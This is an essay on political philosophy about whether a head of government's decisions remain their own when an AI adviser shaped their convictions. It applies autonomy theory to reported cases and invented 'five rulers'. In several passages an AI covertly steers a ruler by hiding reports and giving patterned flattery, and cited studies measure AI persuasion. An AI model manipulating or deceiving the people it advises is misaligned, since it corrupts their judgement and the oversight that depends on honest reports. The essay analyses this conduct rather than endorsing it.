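# Whether a ruler's decisions are still their own when an AI helped form their convictions

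## What it means to call a ruler's decision their own

Personal autonomy means governing oneself by acting on motives that are, in the relevant sense, one's own. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers appeal to it when they ask whose consent counts and whom others may overrule for their own good. It also applies to rulers, and AI advisers raise a hard case. Suppose a head of government signs a decree that postpones regional elections by two years. Nobody threatens the ruler, who would defend the decree warmly if asked. For the past year, however, an AI adviser has summarised the ruler's reports, answered their questions and drafted their speeches, and without it they would never have wanted the postponement. The question is whether signing willingly makes the decision the ruler's own when an AI helped form their desire to sign.

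A ruler's willingness to sign a decision is not enough to show that the decision is their own. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-like AI systems, argues that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. It looks instead at how the person reached the decision, and considers whether they had real alternatives, whether the reasons were theirs, and whether they could have disagreed. The paper presents an argument about ordinary users rather than measurements. Its claim is probably too strong for a head of government, since a willing signature does rule out some things, such as being forced to sign at gunpoint. But a ruler would sign willingly whether the AI had advised them well or quietly steered them, so willingness does not help to distinguish the two cases.

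### Authority, freedom, judgement and goodness

Several nearby ideas are easy to confuse with autonomy, and a ruler can have any of them without it.

Political authority is the right to issue a decree, and it comes from an office. Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002, revised 2018), argue that every agent also has an authority over their own actions that no office confers, because nobody else can make up their mind for them. Anyone, including the leader, can coherently doubt that a leader's power is legitimate, but nobody can decide anything without treating their own judgement as settling what they will do, even if they judge only that they should follow someone's advice. Someone can have either kind of authority without real power. A leader may hold the title and have no say in what happens, and a person may make a decision but have no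 real power over the motives behind it. A court could therefore find a decree valid without settling whether the ruler's decision to issue it was autonomous.

Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough power to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires themselves. A ruler whose parliament blocks every bill has much less freedom than one with an obedient civil service, but may still hold all their convictions autonomously. If nobody coerced a ruler into signing a law, they were free in that respect, but we still don't know where their wish to sign it came from.

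A ruler's decision can also be foolish and still be entirely their own, because governing oneself doesn't require governing oneself well. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes her unfaithful, and he fails by his own standard, since he wanted to do what he had good reason to do. Buss and Westlund still count the killing as his own. They would say the same if he had been too jealous or too vain to take in the evidence. Anyone who excuses him on that ground must also excuse everyone whose character has causes beyond their control.

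Whether autonomy requires moral goodness is more disputed. Most modern accounts put no moral limits on what an autonomous person may want, and Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, reports that many theorists require any correct theory to keep "self-rule" apart from "right-rule". The philosopher Susan Wolf disagrees, using the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to share his values, and who fully endorses them as an adult. Wolf holds that JoJo is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing undermined his capacity to tell right from wrong. She took this to be most people's untutored reaction too, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) reports that experimental data on people's actual reactions do not seem to support her. Those data concern responsibility,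 which is not quite the same as autonomy, and a majority of respondents could not refute Wolf anyway. A more practical reason to keep morality out of the definition here is that if a wicked decree could never be autonomous, it could never be a tyrant's own, with or without an AI, and the AI's role would make no difference to the answer.

### Two deciders or one

Cases in which other people take control of a ruler's decisions are easy to describe. Buss and Westlund give the example of an army, a legislature or a cabinet of ministers that dictates to a president which laws to approve. An observer can identify at least two deciders, each with its own point of view and power, and say which prevailed. A single mind does not contain two such deciders. If a craving drives someone to act against their better judgement, both the craving and the judgement are theirs. Anyone who claims that the craving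 took control of the person's decision must first explain what makes a motive foreign to the person who has it.

In the months before the signature, an AI adviser is a second decider, a separate system that investigators can name and inspect. By the day of the signature, the ruler agrees with the decree and may not remember having thought otherwise, so they are not giving way to anybody. If the ruler had signed against their own view because the AI ran the payroll and could stop the army's wages, the case would be like that of the president and the ministers, and one could settle it without a theory of autonomy. The hard case starts with two parties but ends with the ruler convinced. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether it still matters, once the conviction has settled, that there were two parties at the start.

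### Changed preferences and changed beliefs

A conviction here means a settled attitude that guides decisions. It may be a preference about what to aim for or a belief about what is true or what will happen. An AI could lead a ruler to issue the same decree by changing either one.

In one case, only the ruler's preference changes. They used to care more about the regions' right to choose their own governments than about public order, but after a year of conversations with the AI, they care more about public order. In another case, only a belief changes. The ruler ranks the two aims as before, but now expects a vote this autumn to set off fighting in two provinces, because the reports the AI placed at the top of the pile all supported that prediction.

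The difference between beliefs and preferences matters to anyone who has to judge the case afterwards. Somebody can travel to the two provinces and find out whether fighting is likely, and if it isn't, the ruler can drop the belief and remain much the same person. Travel can't settle whether quiet streets matter less than elections. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also argues that the habit in welfare economics of inferring people's good from their choices becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. An AI delegate might faithfully pursue a ruler's stated objective every time while gradually narrowing the ruler's capacity to revise it.

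Othello's case suggests that a false belief does not by itself make a decision any less the ruler's own, unless the belief is about what the act is. Buss and Westlund observe that if someone does one thing only to avoid another, and the first in fact amounts to the second, then in an obvious sense they have not authorised what they are doing. A ruler who believes that a decree postpones elections, when its clauses abolish them, has not authorised the abolition. But if the decree does only postpone elections, and the ruler knows this and is wrong only about the fighting, then the ruler has authorised the postponement. One could argue more broadly that anyone who acts on bad reasons has failed to authorise the act, since nearly everyone wants in a general way to act on good ones. Some philosophers find this attractive, but it would make almost every serious mistake a loss of self-government,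 including those rulers make without AI.

In practice, changes in what someone believes are hard to separate from changes in what they care about. Someone who expects bloodshed every time the regions vote may, after a few years, stop caring much about regional votes.

### Single decisions and whole persons

Philosophers distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a single decision, from global autonomy, which concerns a whole person. Christman's entry gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their own lives in general but, on some views, cannot control this one habit. Similarly, a ruler might decide autonomously on taxes, defence and appointments while an AI has manipulated them only on regional elections. Conversely, a ruler who leaves nearly everything to the AI might still make one decision for reasons they have held since youth and have checked with old friends.

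Theorists disagree about whether autonomy is primarily a matter of single decisions or of a person's life as a whole. Marina Oshana, whose work Stoljar describes, treats it as a condition of a life over time, which requires actual power over the choices that give the life its direction. Diana Meyers separates the capacity to decide in particular situations from the capacity to decide large questions, such as whether to pursue a career, and thinks an oppressive upbringing can damage the second while leaving the first intact. Her distinction applies fairly well to a ruler, who may choose shrewdly among the three options presented each morning but have lost the ability to ask why there are only three. A historian writing about the decree needs a finding about a single decision, while officials judging whether the ruler is still fit to govern need one about the person, and neither finding follows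 from the other.

The answer also depends on how much autonomy we require. Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of someone who is responsible and can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, partly because responsibility and protection from other people's paternalism seem to depend on it. The basic standard is the fair one for a ruler, since perhaps no ruler has ever met the ideal one, with or without an AI's help.

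### Why an outside cause is not enough

An outside origin is not enough to show that a ruler's conviction isn't their own. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that no person is self-made, in the sense of having a fully formed will that came from nowhere. Rulers get their convictions from parents, schools, party mentors, defeats and books. If an outside cause were enough to disown a conviction, they would have to disown all of these convictions too.

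People also widely accept some deliberate outside shaping. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect preferences, gives the example of public health campaigns, which try to change what smokers want and which many people regard as supporting smokers' agency. Intent to influence therefore does not discredit the resulting preference. But the example does not clear the AI, because the defence of such campaigns rests on the claim that misinformation or addiction had already distorted the preference. Whoever built the AI could make the same claim about the ruler's old attachment to regional elections, and one would still need a way to tell a distorted preference from a merely inconvenient one.

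Incompatibilists hold that if events beyond our control determine our motives, we do not govern ourselves, and we authorise our actions only as a figurehead authorises the decisions that others make her sign. They may be right. But if everything has such causes, their view treats the AI and the ruler's old schoolteacher alike, so we cannot use it to decide whether the AI made a difference. That requires an account that distinguishes outside influences that contribute to self-government from those that, in Buss and Westlund's phrase, make "a mockery of our authority".

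Four families of accounts try to explain what makes a decision someone's own. On endorsement accounts, a motive is the ruler's own if it fits the higher-order desires, values or plans they have now, however these arose. In Harry Frankfurt's version, the person must want to be moved by the desire that moves them. On historical accounts, a motive is the ruler's own only if it came about in an acceptable way. Much of the appeal of these accounts comes from an objection to endorsement accounts that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the problem of manipulation. A hypnotist could implant the higher-order desires along with the rest, and the ruler's motives would still count as their own on an endorsement account. Reasons-responsive accounts require that what moves the ruler would change if there were good reasons to act otherwise. If no report from the provinces could now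 talk the ruler out of the postponement, the decision probably would not count as their own on these accounts, however strongly they endorse it. Relational accounts concern the person's position among others. Some treat relationships as causes that build or damage the capacity for self-government. Others make relationships part of what autonomy is, so a ruler who reflects very well might still lack autonomy because they have no real alternatives.

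These accounts can conflict about the same case. If five rulers sign the same decree after different dealings with an AI, any two accounts may differ on which of the decisions were the rulers' own. A philosopher can also combine accounts, for example by requiring both that the ruler endorses the conviction now and that it was formed in an acceptable way. None of the accounts is generally accepted.

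### Whether humans control the regime

Even if we knew whether a ruler's convictions were their own, we would still need to ask whether the regime is human-controlled. A regime is human-controlled if its major decisions depend on the aims of one or more humans who can correct them. It does not have to be democratic or just. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which is about people who delegate tasks to AI assistants, argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out. The same applies to a ruler's signature on a decree, which is also a final choice.

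Whether a ruler's decision is their own is a separate question from whether a human controls the outcome. A ruler might use their own judgment in deciding to postpone the elections, then find that AI systems carry out the decision in ways that nobody in the government can stop or amend. Or a minister might secretly set the AI's instructions and use it to influence the ruler for a year. The ruler's autonomy would then be in serious doubt, but a human, the minister, would control the outcome. The test for human control therefore has to be based on whose aims the decisions follow and who can reverse them, whether or not the accounts of autonomy count those decisions as the ruler's own.

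## Establishing what the AI did and what the ruler knew

Applying an account of autonomy to a decree requires knowing what passed between the ruler and the AI. A court reviewing the decree, a parliamentary inquiry and a historian writing decades later would look for much the same facts, but which facts matter depends on the account of autonomy being applied.

| Fact to establish | Who needs it |
|---|---|
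| Which attitude changed, when, and whether it was a belief or an aim | Everyone, since this is the thing to be judged |
| What the ruler now thinks of the conviction | Endorsement accounts, which need little else |
| What the AI said, left out and praised | Historical accounts, and reasons-responsive accounts if the AI may have got round the ruler's judgement |
| What the ruler knew about this at the time | Historical accounts, especially if the ruler might object on learning more |
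| How the ruler reacted when someone brought contrary evidence | Reasons-responsive accounts |
| What other sources and staff the ruler had | Relational accounts, and reasons-responsive accounts if contrary evidence could no longer reach the ruler |
| Who set the AI's aims and could change them | Anyone judging whether humans control the regime |

The ruler's own memory is poor evidence of when a conviction changed, because someone who changes their mind gradually may sincerely think they always held the new view. Cabinet minutes, old speeches and letters to friends are better evidence. If the minutes show that the ruler wanted to postpone the election before using the AI, the AI can at most have strengthened that wish or supplied arguments for it.

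Omissions are even harder to establish, because a complete log of the conversations doesn't show what the AI held back. To find what it left out, an investigator has to compare the log with the material the AI had available, such as the full set of reports from the provinces. Praise also takes some work to assess, because one compliment means little. But an investigator might find that the AI complimented the ruler nearly every time they leaned towards postponement and hardly ever when they leaned the other way.

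An investigator who reads only the ruler's own chats may also miss an AI that influenced the ruler through their staff. In a letter about presidential use of chatbots, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite a CNN story about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A commander who read the report would have had no reason to think an AI had shaped their belief about the cargo. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* describes a smaller, similar mistake, in which a summary attached to an amendment to a US defence bill accidentally included text from Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

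Even a full set of records may not settle the most important question, whether the AI made any difference, because rulers hear a great deal of advice that agrees with what they already think. To show influence, an investigator needs some evidence of what the ruler would have believed or wanted without the AI, usually from before the conversation.

### Donald Trump and Grok

A reported case involving the American president shows how many of these facts can be missing even after wide press coverage. *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME article of 1 October (Cortellessa, 2026), reported that Donald Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. Musk had been Trump's adviser, and his company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. According to an official who was present, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, and also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured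 their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats After Report He Asked AI How Venezuelans*, Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026.

If the official's account is right, a president consulted an AI about a prediction a few weeks before he ordered an operation to which it was relevant. Even this modest finding depends on one unnamed person's description of a conversation that lasted hours.

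Some of the coverage went further. A TechCrunch headline, cited in the footnotes of the Democrats' letter, said Grok had reportedly encouraged Trump to capture Maduro. El Diario de Sonora's *Demócratas investigarán a Trump por usar la IA Grok de Elon Musk* (2026) refers to "planning sessions" in the Oval Office. But Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat pe*, a Romanian report based on the news agency EFE, notes that nothing in TIME's information indicates that Grok recommended the capture. Answering a question, encouraging an operation and helping to plan it are very different roles, and an inquiry should go back to the official who was in the room before deciding which one Grok played.

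The order of events also makes it hard to credit Grok with the policy. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) reports that Trump publicly confirmed on 15 October 2025 that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela. He declined to say whether their purpose was to overthrow Maduro. By then the United States was also attacking boats that it linked to drug trafficking, and Trump had raised the possibility of strikes on land. He therefore seems to have wanted to act against Maduro's government well before the meeting. These facts don't show when he decided to capture Maduro, and he may still have been undecided in December.

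If he was undecided and worried mainly that Venezuelans would rally round their president, Grok's answer could have changed his belief about that, and with it his decision. If he had already approved the plan, or already expected crowds to celebrate, the answer would have changed nothing. The public evidence is consistent with both possibilities. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. According to IBTimes UK, Euronews likewise found that the reporting raises the question of influence without settling it.

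There is even less reason to think that Grok changed one of Trump's aims. He reportedly asked how people would react, which is a question of fact. The reported answer included a judgement of Maduro as well as a forecast, and such a judgement could harden somebody's wish to remove him. But it would not have made much difference unless Trump had thought better of Maduro beforehand, and his administration had already designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation.

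In most versions of the story, Trump came to think Grok was "ingenious" after the capture in January, when Venezuelans celebrated as Grok had predicted. His admiration is therefore weak evidence of how much weight he gave its answer in December. The accuracy of the forecast also does not show that the advice was balanced. El Diario de Sonora reports that Venezuela's interior minister put the number killed in the raid at more than 100. Nobody has reported whether Grok mentioned likely deaths, or whether Trump asked about them.

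A president has intelligence agencies, diplomats and military planners, but what they told Trump about Venezuelan opinion isn't public. The Democrats complain in their letter that he consulted Grok and not Congress before the attack. If they are right, this may be a serious breach of the constitution, but their complaint is about who had the right to authorise the operation. Trump could have bypassed Congress and still checked Grok's forecast with other people.

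The letter gives more information about who set the AI's aims. It says that Musk altered Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 the altered chatbot praised Hitler. This is good evidence that Grok's owner could change its answers on political subjects, but not that he changed its answer about Venezuela. The letter also describes Musk's business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, as a security risk. If those interests had slanted Grok's answer, the slant would probably have favoured Maduro. Because Musk was at the meeting, an inquiry would also have to separate Grok's contribution from anything he said there.

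### The request for the prompts

Much of the missing evidence may exist in chat logs. In a letter dated 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, then the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, told Trump to preserve every prompt that he and his staff had submitted to chatbots in the course of official duties, together with the answers. Their legal basis was the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes official presidential records public property. They also requested a closed-door briefing on ten topics by 11 November. According to IBTimes UK, one topic was Trump's own chatbot use, including any in the presence of outsiders such as Musk. MeriTalk reports that they also wanted to know whether AI companies could keep or read White House prompts, and whether the White House logs and audits what its employees type.

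The logs would show the wording of the Venezuela question, what Trump asked before and after it, and whether Grok mentioned risks. A leading question would suggest that he wanted support for a view he already had. But prompts and answers alone would not show what instructions xAI had given the model or what Trump believed when he began.

The logs also may not survive. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, but the administration disputes what the law requires. According to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in April 2026 that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. Historians have sued to preserve White House papers and messages. *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy* (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026) reports that thirteen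 senators feared the White House's new policy could lead to the unlawful destruction of important records. For the rest of the government, FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI results they rely on in making decisions, but the agencies themselves judge when a use counts as more than personal convenience.

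It remains unclear whether the White House gave the briefing by 11 November. The Democrats had meanwhile won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, had noted that a victory in the House would put Raskin and Garcia in line to chair their committees. As chairs, they could subpoena the logs instead of requesting them. According to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, that power would begin on 3 January 2027. Their tracker of planned technology investigations suggests that attention had moved elsewhere by late November. Its entries from 23 November to 1 December include a new letter to Trump, signed by Raskin and Garcia, about the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, but none mentions Grok.

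### Lee Jae-myung and Ulf Kristersson

When reporters asked Trump how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has been more open. He published an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. The Korea Times reports that he did so to support his side in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

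Because Lee published the answer, his opponents could test it. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, asked Gemini about the issue herself and received a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the agency heads' attendance was risky, since it could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the reply he wanted. If she was right, the AI did little to form his conviction, and he used it to defend a position he had already taken. But the conflicting answers don't prove that either politician framed the question unfairly. Chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions, according to Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, two researchers the newspaper cites.

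In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a "second opinion". He said he wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Using a chatbot this way might make a leader more responsive to reasons, since it supplies objections that loyal staff may be slow to raise. But Kristersson only described his habit and did not publish the conversations, so an assessor would know more about how he meant to use the AI than about how it affected his opinions.

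### Evidence that AI can change political attitudes

None of these cases shows an AI changing a leader's mind. But experiments on ordinary people show that conversations with AI can change political attitudes, and give some idea of how much.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position and then talked with a model that argued for it. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective methods worked largely by filling the conversation with factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. This is worrying for a ruler who takes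 a large number of facts as a sign of good advice.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The models relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of it false, which suggests that much of the shift came from changed beliefs about the candidates rather than changed aims.

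*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of values. The researchers used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, push them into value judgements that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe potential for a distorted picture of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and for distorted value judgements in roughly one in 2,100. Users tended to rate conversations with more of this potential more favourably, at least at the time. If that holds for rulers, their satisfaction with an AI adviser is poor evidence that its influence was harmless. However, the researchers measured the potential for harm from the text of the conversations and did not follow users to see whose values had changed.

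No head of government is reported to have taken part in the experiments, and the study of Claude did not single out such users. Rulers may be harder to persuade than the average participant, since they have firm political views, expert staff and opponents eager to correct them. They may also be easier to persuade, because a ruler could consult the same AI every day for a year, while most participants had a single conversation. There is little evidence for either guess. An average shift of four points could mean that most people's views changed slightly or that a few people's views changed a lot, so an investigator would still have to find out whether this particular ruler's views changed at all.

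### Five rulers and one decree

In real cases, it's hard to tell whether two accounts of autonomy conflict about a ruler or whether somebody is missing a fact. Invented cases avoid this problem because we can stipulate the facts. The five rulers below all sign the same decree, which postpones the next national election by two years.

On the day they sign the decree, all five rulers hold the same lawful office and nobody threatens them. Each understands what the decree does and signs it willingly. Each would explain that a vote on schedule would set off fighting in two provinces, and that preventing the fighting is worth the delay. The real danger in the provinces is also the same, so luck does not make some of them right and others wrong. Four of them began the year intending to hold the election on time and would not have changed their minds without the AI. The consenting ruler had already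 chosen to postpone it. Every case leaves open who set the AI's aims, because the answer could vary without changing anything in the ruler's own history.

**The persuaded ruler** changed their mind after open argument. The AI said that it favoured postponement, gave its reasons, and presented the reports against postponement as well as those for it. The ruler took the argument to the interior minister, the governors of the two provinces and an old political rival. Some disagreed, and the ruler considered their objections before deciding. The ruler changed their belief about how likely fighting was, but still gives elections and public order the same relative weight. They know how the AI influenced them, and can still get information and have orders carried out without it.

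**The steered ruler** came to the same belief through influence they did not notice. Every morning the AI put the most alarming reports first and left out the calmer ones. It also praised the ruler's courage whenever they spoke of delaying the vote, and the ruler began to think the delay necessary and to want it more. The ruler knew that the AI summarised the reports, but not how it chose them or that its praise followed a pattern. Other officials could have corrected the ruler's view of the situation, but the ruler saw no reason to ask them. The ruler still believes that an honest adviser presents both sides, and would object if they saw the logs.

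**The remade ruler** went through the same hidden selection and the same praise, and knew just as little about them at the time, but the process continued until it also changed the standards by which the ruler judges advice. The ruler used to want both sides of a question, but now thinks that a strong leader should not hear reports that weaken their resolve, and that an adviser who filters out such reports is doing the job well. If shown the logs, this ruler would approve of the whole process, including the concealment.

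**The dependent ruler** had the same open conversations as the persuaded ruler, checked the argument with the same people, and changed the same belief for the same reasons. Between then and the signature, the government closed its own analysis offices, and the officials who could draft or carry out an order without the AI left. When signing, the ruler knows that all their information comes through the AI and that no remaining staff can act without it. The AI has not deceived the ruler, but if it began to, the ruler would have no independent way to find out.

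**The consenting ruler** decided to postpone the election before involving the AI, for the same reasons the others now give. But they had promised voters an election on time, and doubts about breaking that promise kept them from signing. They asked the AI to remove those doubts by choosing what they read and praising their firmness. The AI used the same methods on the steered ruler, but the consenting ruler requested them and understood how they worked. Other sources of information remained available throughout. After several weeks the doubts were gone, and the ruler signed.

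## Testing whether the ruler endorses the conviction

All five rulers would defend the decree if asked, but people can defend an action and still wish something else had led them to take it. Endorsement accounts of autonomy depend on that difference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account in 1971, and most later versions try to correct it.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. A ruler may want to postpone an election and also want to hold it on time. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually leads them to act, so if the ruler signs an order postponing the election, their will was the desire to postpone.

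People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but who doesn't want the craving to make him take it. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire should lead to action. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions was essential to being a person, and he called anyone without them a wanton. Small children are wantons, and so is an adult who reasons well about how to get what they want but doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

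Frankfurt illustrated the account with addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win, but it never does. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that is literally his, but he can still say that the force behind it is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it. But he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him and has in that way made it his own.

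A ruler with an AI adviser could resemble Frankfurt's willing addict. Suppose the AI was so persuasive that the ruler would have signed whether or not they approved of their new conviction. On Frankfurt's account, the decision can still be the ruler's own if they do want to act on that conviction. An assessor who applies this account does not have to show that the ruler could have resisted.

The assessor asks whether the ruler, on reflection and without unresolved conflict, wants this conviction to guide their decisions. The test is of the conviction rather than the decree, because a ruler may hate postponing an election and still want concern for lives in the provinces to decide the matter. Such a ruler is not conflicted about their motive, despite regretting the postponement.

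Frankfurt designed the test for desires, but it can also cover beliefs. *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt 2005) gives the example of an obsessional thought that the sun is about to explode, which occurs in his mind but is not what he really thinks. Likewise, an AI's briefings might leave a ruler with a picture of burning villages that they can't shake off, even though they think fighting is unlikely whenever they consider the matter. If the picture drove them to sign, they would not be acting on what they really believed.

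### Values, plans and cares

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) looks at what people value instead of what they want to want. A squash player who is losing badly may strongly want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing good in doing it. For Watson, people's values are roughly the principles and ends they would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Their actions are unfree when their motives diverge from those values.

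This changes what an assessor asks and when. Watson points out that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last. A ruler might feel sure each morning, after an alarming briefing and a compliment, that postponing the vote is right, but think it unnecessary by Sunday afternoon. The Sunday view would be the better guide to their values. Watson also distinguishes values from attitudes left over from upbringing. Someone taught as a child that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it when they no longer see any reason to stay married. A ruler's lingering unease about delaying a vote could be a similar habit.

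Buss and Westlund explain in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Michael Bratman's account also requires people's actions to fit their longer-term plans. These plans help to make a person more than a series of passing states of mind. A ruler who signs the postponement while still hiring polling staff for the original date has not clearly made up their mind. Four of the rulers began the year intending to hold the vote on time, but this doesn't count against them, because people can govern themselves while changing their plans. The assessor needs to know whether they gave up that plan or merely acted against it.

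In his later work Frankfurt put more weight on wholeheartedness, which means that no higher-order desire opposes the motive on which the person acts. Wholeheartedness does not require enthusiasm, since Frankfurt says that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation" and still make them their own. He also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone may willingly flick away a crumb but not mind if the desire to do so disappeared. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. An assessor can therefore get some evidence from the ruler's behaviour over time, such as whether they returned to the case for postponement when their interest in it flagged. It would be weaker evidence of caring if the ruler did so only because the AI kept raising the subject.

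### The five rulers, and some who would fail

As described, all five rulers pass this test. The persuaded ruler is the easiest case, since they weighed the argument with other people and want its conclusion to guide them. The dependent ruler may be unhappy about having no independent staff, but that does not mean they are conflicted about the conviction.

The steered ruler also passes, because they currently want their fear of fighting to decide the matter. They would object if they saw the logs, but they haven't seen them. An assessor who shows them the logs and then asks again is adding a historical condition to the test. The remade ruler passes more securely, because they would still approve after seeing the logs.

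The consenting ruler is the only one who had the kind of conflict that interested Frankfurt. Some weeks before signing, they wanted their desire to postpone to prevail, but doubts about breaking a promise stood in its way. The AI then brought their will into line with what they wanted it to be. Frankfurt held in 1971 that people exercise freedom of the will when they secure this agreement, so on his account the ruler resembles an unwilling addict who has found a cure. Watson's version gives more reason for doubt. If the ruler valued keeping promises to voters, the AI weakened one of their values rather than just clearing away an old habit. By the day they sign, however, nothing in the ruler opposes the decree, and Watson's test also concerns the values people hold when they act.

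All five rulers pass this test, so it can't help anyone choose between them, but it does exclude other rulers. For example, a ruler might suspect that the AI's briefings are slanted and want their old commitment to elections to decide the question. They have asked an aide to take the tablet away after dinner, and have twice sent the draft decree back unsigned, but the fear returns each morning. The third time, they sign, and tell their secretary that they wish they could stop listening to the AI. This ruler resembles the unwilling addict and fails the test.

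A ruler could also fail the test because they cannot decide whether they want the fear or the promise to govern them. Frankfurt thought that such a conflict, if severe enough, turns a person into a helpless bystander to their own motives. A wanton ruler, who acts on whichever feeling is strongest and has no view about which should win, would fail without any inner struggle. In all these cases, diaries and private remarks are better evidence than speeches, because rulers have good reasons to look resolute in public.

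### Cruel decrees and obedient rulers

Frankfurt did not restrict the grounds for second-order volitions. He allowed that people may form them capriciously, irresponsibly and without any thought of morality. Gerald Dworkin, another leading defender of an endorsement account, wrote that an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave". Philosophers call accounts that allow this content-neutral.

Suppose the decree had also ordered the army to shell the two provinces. A court would be wrong to conclude from the order's cruelty alone that the AI had made the choice for the ruler. If the ruler had opposed attacks on civilians for thirty years, the sudden change would give investigators a reason to look for signs of inner conflict. An unexpected act of mercy by a lifelong tyrant would deserve the same scrutiny.

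The slave in Dworkin's remark is harder to accept. Frankfurt mentions in passing a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, even though he doesn't know what it is. A ruler could admire an AI in the same way, and wholeheartedly want to follow its recommendations, whatever they are. A strict endorsement account gives no reason to deny that this ruler's decisions are their own, even though the ruler would have signed the opposite decree if the AI had recommended it.

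### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

Watson raised the most famous objection to Frankfurt's account. Suppose a ruler wants their concern for public order to prevail over their attachment to elections. That want is itself a desire, and the ruler may have acquired it from the AI along with the concern for order. Watson asks why it should count as the person's own view more than any other desire does. He argues that adding second-order desires to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A third-order desire could back one of them, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

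Frankfurt saw this problem and answered in 1971 that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire, which leaves no question about higher orders to settle. Watson found this arbitrary if it meant only that the person refuses to go on. If decisive commitment is more than that, the commitment itself makes the desire the person's own, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary. He also thought Frankfurt's picture of decision-making was unrealistic. Rulers usually ask which policy is best before they ask which of their desires they want to act on.

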